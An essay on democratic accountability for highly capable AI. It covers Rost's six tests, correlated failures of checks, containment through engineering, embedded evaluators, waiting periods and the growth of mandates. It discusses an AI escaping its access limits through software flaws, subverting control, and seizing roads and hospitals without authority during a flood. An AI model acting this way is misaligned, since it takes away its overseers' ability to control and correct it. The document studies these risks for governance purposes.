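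Expectations can also make a handover to AI more likely, because people who believe it is certain have little reason to resist it. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, describes a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will come to run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that, by his account, people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

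Ball rejects the consensus. He argues that if its supporters had known five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human control than has occurred. This is fair evidence that the process is slower than they thought. Ball concedes that he could be wrong if companies run by AI start to beat those run by people.

Whether competition has to remove human influence depends on what each side gains by going first. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a poorer meal, but will do so only out of fear that the others won't stay.

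The same reasoning applies to two countries deciding whether to keep people in charge of their AI systems. Suppose that each gets 4 if both keep human control and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that country gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will keep human control with probability q should do the same if

4q ≥ 3q + 2(1 − q)

which means that q has to be at least two-thirds. Neither country wants to drop human control, so a credible assurance about the other would be enough to prevent it.

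But if being the only one to drop control were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by dropping it whatever the other did, and no assurance would help. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think the advantage could be that large. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the country in the lead.

One proposal is a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Assurance also requires verification. Inspectors can count a rival's data centres, but it is much harder to tell whether its officials still make the decisions or only click "approve".

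## Which accountability mechanisms survive a large difference in ability

Officials who keep the final say over an AI system still need a way to hold it to account. Democracies have experience with this because they regularly give power to people who know far more than voters do, and central banks are the best-developed example.

### How a parliament controls a central bank

Politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. Many countries therefore let a central bank set interest rates without the government's approval. Few members of parliament could do the bank's forecasting, but they can read its minutes and question its leaders, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end.

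Rost matches these arrangements to three parts of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguished:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can see what an institution does and why.
- **Answerability:** some forum, such as a parliamentary committee, can require the institution to justify its decisions.
- **Sanction:** poor performance has consequences.

Each part of accountability can make up for weakness in another. If a central bank's minutes are too vague to explain a rise in interest rates, a committee can question the governor. If her answers are no better, the government can decline to reappoint her. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that parliament should also give a central bank a clear but limited mandate. An inflation target of 2% helps because anyone can compare it with the published inflation figure.

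These arrangements work because legislators can judge at least some of what they hear, with help from their own economists and from figures that usually come from a separate statistics office.

### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that theories of government take this ability for granted because they assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and the people they govern. A legislator knows less than a central banker, for example, but could follow the banker's reasoning with some effort. Political philosophers had no reason to state this assumption, because all rulers so far have been human.

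Rost sets six tests and applies each one to an existing arrangement where the difference in ability is bounded, meaning that overseers can still judge performance independently. Rost then applies all six to an imagined AI authority that is far more capable than any human institution at most of the work of government. This difference is radical, meaning that overseers can no longer judge performance for themselves. The imagined authority has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Rost also assumes that people can override it, that its mandate needs regular renewal, and that it is trying to do its job.

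| Test | Question | Existing example | What might fix the AI authority's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to citizens? | COMPAS risk scores | New political theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Technical progress |
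| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutions |

In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Corrigibility then depended on the dictator having only a modest advantage over other Romans and having to live among them afterwards. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, even though the leaders who held them were also human.

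The last column of the table reflects three classes of failure. Rost calls a failure "contingent" if technical progress could remove it, for example by letting people read a system's reasoning. A failure is "design-tractable" if better institutions might fix it. Fixing a "theory-requiring" failure takes new ideas about what would count as success. For instance, Rawls's account of public reason doesn't explain what a proper justification would look like if nobody can follow a ruler's reasons.

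Rost admits that this classification is debatable. If an AI system's reasons turned out to be opaque but comprehensible, better tools could reveal them, and the failure of public reason would become contingent. One of the two failures that supposedly need new theory therefore depends on whether there are useful reasons that no person could follow, which is unsettled.

### Checks that fail together

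Rost's central claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together when the difference in ability is radical, because all three require people who can judge what an institution does. A human institution, by contrast, can do badly on one of these tests and well on the others.

An AI system could publish every step of its reasoning and answer every question from a committee, but this wouldn't help if the committee couldn't follow the steps or assess the answers. The committee would also have no good basis for deciding when to impose a sanction.

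Checks can become much less effective together even if no single check gets worse, as with AI checkers that share blind spots. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of faults let eight faults in 1,000 through (0.2³ = 0.8%). If all three depend on the same lost ability, they may miss the same 20%, which lets 200 through. An auditor who measured each check separately would notice no difference, because each would still miss 20%.

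A small overlap is enough to do much of this damage. Imagine that 5% of faults are beyond every reviewer's understanding, and that the checks miss the others independently, at a rate that still makes each check miss 20% overall. That rate is 15.8%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 ≈ 0.20. All three checks then miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

or 54 faults in 1,000. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to 51, because 50 of the faults are ones that no reviewer can recognise.

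Rost has no data on how much real checks on AI overlap, so the size of the effect is unknown. Human institutions can also fail together. Rost cites the 2008 financial crisis, when fragmented supervision and low capital requirements made each other worse. That example undermines the claim that checks were independent until now, but it makes the mechanism easier to believe.

A government that wants reliable checks should ask what each one depends on. Three committees that read the same AI-written report may amount to a single check. A gauge that shows whether a river has flooded is a separate check, because people can read it without understanding how the AI system manages the river.

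### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with you. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time.

By this standard, a benevolent AI system can still dominate people. If it allocated public housing fairly for twenty years and nobody could challenge its decisions, the tenants would be well housed but in the same position as the slave, however much longer the fair decisions continued. A tribunal that could understand and overturn those decisions would change their position. Pettit accepts that a state can use force without dominating its citizens if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

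Existing institutions meet this standard only partly. Voters don't elect the European Commission, but national governments, the European Parliament and the courts can block much of what it does. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix argue that these checks are not enough, because the EU lacks real political competition over its policies.

The usual remedy for domination is reform, such as a stronger court or a narrower mandate. Rost argues that such reforms do not address domination that comes from the difference in ability itself. Overseers gain little from the power to override a system if they can't tell when to use it.

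A system that can outthink people does not necessarily have the power to interfere with them. A housing system that can only recommend evictions to an official cannot evict anyone itself. It gains that power in practice if the official approves every recommendation, as reviewers often do. Reform can therefore still target how much power people give the system.

### Did Rost assume the answer?

A critic could say that Rost's method guarantees the result. The six tests come largely from theories that require citizens to understand and contest power, and Rost applies them to a system that is by definition beyond citizens' understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, whereas rigged tests would have failed them all. For example, central banks mostly pass the accountability test, while COMPAS partly fails the legitimacy test.

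That reply shows that human institutions can pass, but the complaint is about the AI authority. Rost calls a difference radical when overseers can no longer judge a system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so checks that depend on their judgement will fail almost by definition. The tests can't show whether any AI system will create such a difference, or in which areas of government. They are more useful for sorting failures by what might fix them.

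Rost also considers only one AI authority, and accepts that several systems with different aims could check one another. Such checks would help most with resilience and non-domination. They would help less with public reason, because citizens who can't follow one system's reasons would gain little from being given another's that they also can't follow.

### Limiting power instead of matching intelligence

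In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that control depends on how much power AI systems have, meaning their ability to change their environment, rather than on whether humans and AI have comparable minds. The usual account of the danger is that greater capabilities give AI systems more power, and people then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want to stop this from giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power.

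They borrow most of their methods from engineering and computer security. If a water company uses an AI agent to manage its reservoirs, for instance, it could apply several at once:

- **Least privilege:** the agent can read water levels but not customers' bank details.
- **A circuit breaker:** the system stops if the agent tries to release more than a set volume of water.
- **A fail-safe:** the gates return to a safe position if the agent malfunctions.
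- **Auditing:** inspectors regularly compare the agent's results with its stated goals.

The first three mechanisms don't require anyone to follow the agent's reasoning, so they could survive a very large difference in ability. Rost is more doubtful. An AI authority might stay under control because it wants to, because its design prevents it from escaping, or because it isn't capable enough to escape. Rost rules out the last because it contradicts the assumption of superior capability, and notes that nobody has demonstrated a design that would hold such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system can be very good at planning water supplies and still have no access to the gates. That answer works as long as the system can't find a flaw in the software that restricts its access.

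Automatic limits work only against dangers that someone foresaw. A circuit breaker that measures water volume, for example, wouldn't react if the agent sent a permitted amount to the wrong valley. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that undoing an agent's actions also requires a safe earlier state to return to. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, because it needs more access to do more of the company's work.

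Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour well-controlled AI. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records. They admit that the opposite happened in social media, partly because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. The harm from a pension reform that goes wrong over forty years would be similarly hard to trace.

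They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at many real-world tasks. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The recent tie between professional forecasters and AI bots fits that prediction, but the bots were far behind a year earlier. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the prediction will have been wrong. The case for limiting AI's power would still hold, because restricting what an agent can do makes sense however well it forecasts.

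### Evaluators inside AI companies

If overseers could judge a system with more time, people or tools, the remedy is to provide those. AI companies have begun to do this by letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Outside testers used to examine a model mostly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the finished model can't reveal those risks.

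In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

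NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider OpenAI's pilot far more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether it looked and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

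Another weakness of such evaluations is that the company chooses and pays its evaluator, whereas a central bank doesn't choose or pay the committee that questions it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

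In Bovens's terms, evaluators provide transparency and some answerability but no sanction. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings have no influence on a company's decisions.

Evaluators also can't learn from a company what it doesn't know. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Access can close that gap because it is a difference in information. But in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Where that is true, even evaluators with perfect access would understand the model no better than its makers do.

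### Waiting periods

Evaluators need time as well as access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause and proposed principles for legislation. One principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During this period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

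A waiting period would delay AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates are similar, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent.

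Amodei had hoped that slower development might gain a year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because each day of the 60-day wait already adds less delay than each day of the 14-day wait.

Oversight depends more on what reviewers can do during the waiting period than on when superintelligence arrives. A six-week assessment like Transluce's would fit into 60 days but not 14, and a four-month assessment like Apollo Research's would not fit into 90. A waiting period is therefore useful only if companies give evaluators access by its first day.

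Amodei would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. This would add the sanction that evaluators lack. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability still works fairly well when people can't follow an AI system's reasoning, because a court can instead judge the company's conduct, such as whether it tested the model and acted on warnings. But damages don't help when nobody can trace or repair the harm.

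### What regulators can do

The European Commission can already impose strong sanctions. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which most AI agents run on. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

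The European Commission's ability to judge the models is less certain. Its AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with very different jobs, while METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues report that technical roles pay $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They add that the Act gives no clear guidance on how the office should get the computing power it needs to test models. More money would fix much of this gap, so it is a difference of degree.

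The Act also doesn't clearly oblige organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out the oversight measures suppliers specify. Citizens can't sue under the Act itself, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the authorities.

The United States has less in place. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Members of Congress have proposed requiring a working off switch for the most powerful models and having the government assign independent testers. Kornbluh also proposes writing default rules into the law that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. These rules would protect the public even when the agency is overwhelmed, but Congress would have to choose sensible ones in advance.

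Kornbluh also points out that the president can now fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Democracies control experts partly through leaders who can be replaced, but a regulator who can be fired for an unwelcome finding provides weak oversight.

### How a narrow mandate grows

If people can't judge a system even with more staff, access and time, the remaining option is to let less depend on their judgment of it. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess its results, which would rule out using it for most of a national budget. Keeping it within those areas is difficult, and Rost describes three ways its mandate could expand.

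Legislatures may choose to expand an AI system's authority. If a system manages one river well, parliament may give it the other rivers, and later farm subsidies. Each step can be democratic and sensible, but a parliament that handed over 5% of its remaining decisions every year would have fewer than half left after 14 years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Rost proposes writing the limits into the constitution, where they are harder to change.

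A crisis may also expand the AI system's mandate. During a flood, the system might save lives by taking control of roads and hospitals without authority, and parliament would probably approve afterwards. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who may do what in an emergency and when those powers end.

The boundaries of a mandate are rarely clear. Water affects farming, and farming affects trade, so a system that is good at spotting such connections can always find a reason to extend its work. Rost proposes an independent body to rule on the boundaries. This body would have the same trouble as other overseers if it had to assess the system's arguments. Simple prohibitions, such as barring a system that manages water from setting food prices, would be easier to enforce because anyone can tell when they are broken.

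The EU has tried a boundary check of this kind. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks that the issue a draft law covers should be left to member states, the Commission has to review the draft, though it can still go ahead. Parliaments first triggered this "yellow card" in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so because national governments didn't support it.

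### Expiry dates, rival systems and reserved decisions

Periodic reauthorisation makes a system's powers lapse unless the legislature renews them, so nobody has to prove that the system has failed to end them. But legislators can refuse renewal only if people can still do the system's work. A government could preserve that ability by having staff manage the river without the system for a month each year and accepting somewhat worse results. Rost's imagined authority had a limited mandate and regular renewal but still failed at least four of the six tests for structural reasons, so these remedies are unlikely to be enough alone.

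Using several AI systems avoids dependence on a single one, and disagreement between them warns officials of a mistake even if no one can follow the systems' reasoning. If two systems recommend very different water levels for the same dam, at least one is wrong, and officials can choose the more cautious option while they investigate. Agreement is less informative because AI systems increasingly make the same mistakes.

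Reserving some decisions for people is the remedy that depends least on their ability. Rost notes that the principle of subsidiarity has two parts. The first assigns each task to the lowest level of government that can do it effectively, which favours a more capable AI system whenever people do the task badly. The second is that communities have good reason to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. This second part still applies however capable AI becomes, because it doesn't depend on people deciding well.

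The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a version of this for the United States. Federal law would require an identifiable person to review every life-altering decision by AI and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Agencies would also publish lists of the AI systems they use, with each system's known limitations and how to appeal. It is harder to write reasons without thinking than to click "approve" without thinking, unless the reviewer gets an AI system to write them.

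Governments have long used limited mandates, expiry dates and reserved powers to control other people, with mixed success, but they have hardly any experience of using them on AI. Utah's temporary agreement with Nolla Health is a small example, though it doesn't test a radical difference in ability, because physicians can judge every prescription. The state has already moved from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it issue new ones. Each step may have been reasonable, and Rost expects larger mandates to grow in the same way.
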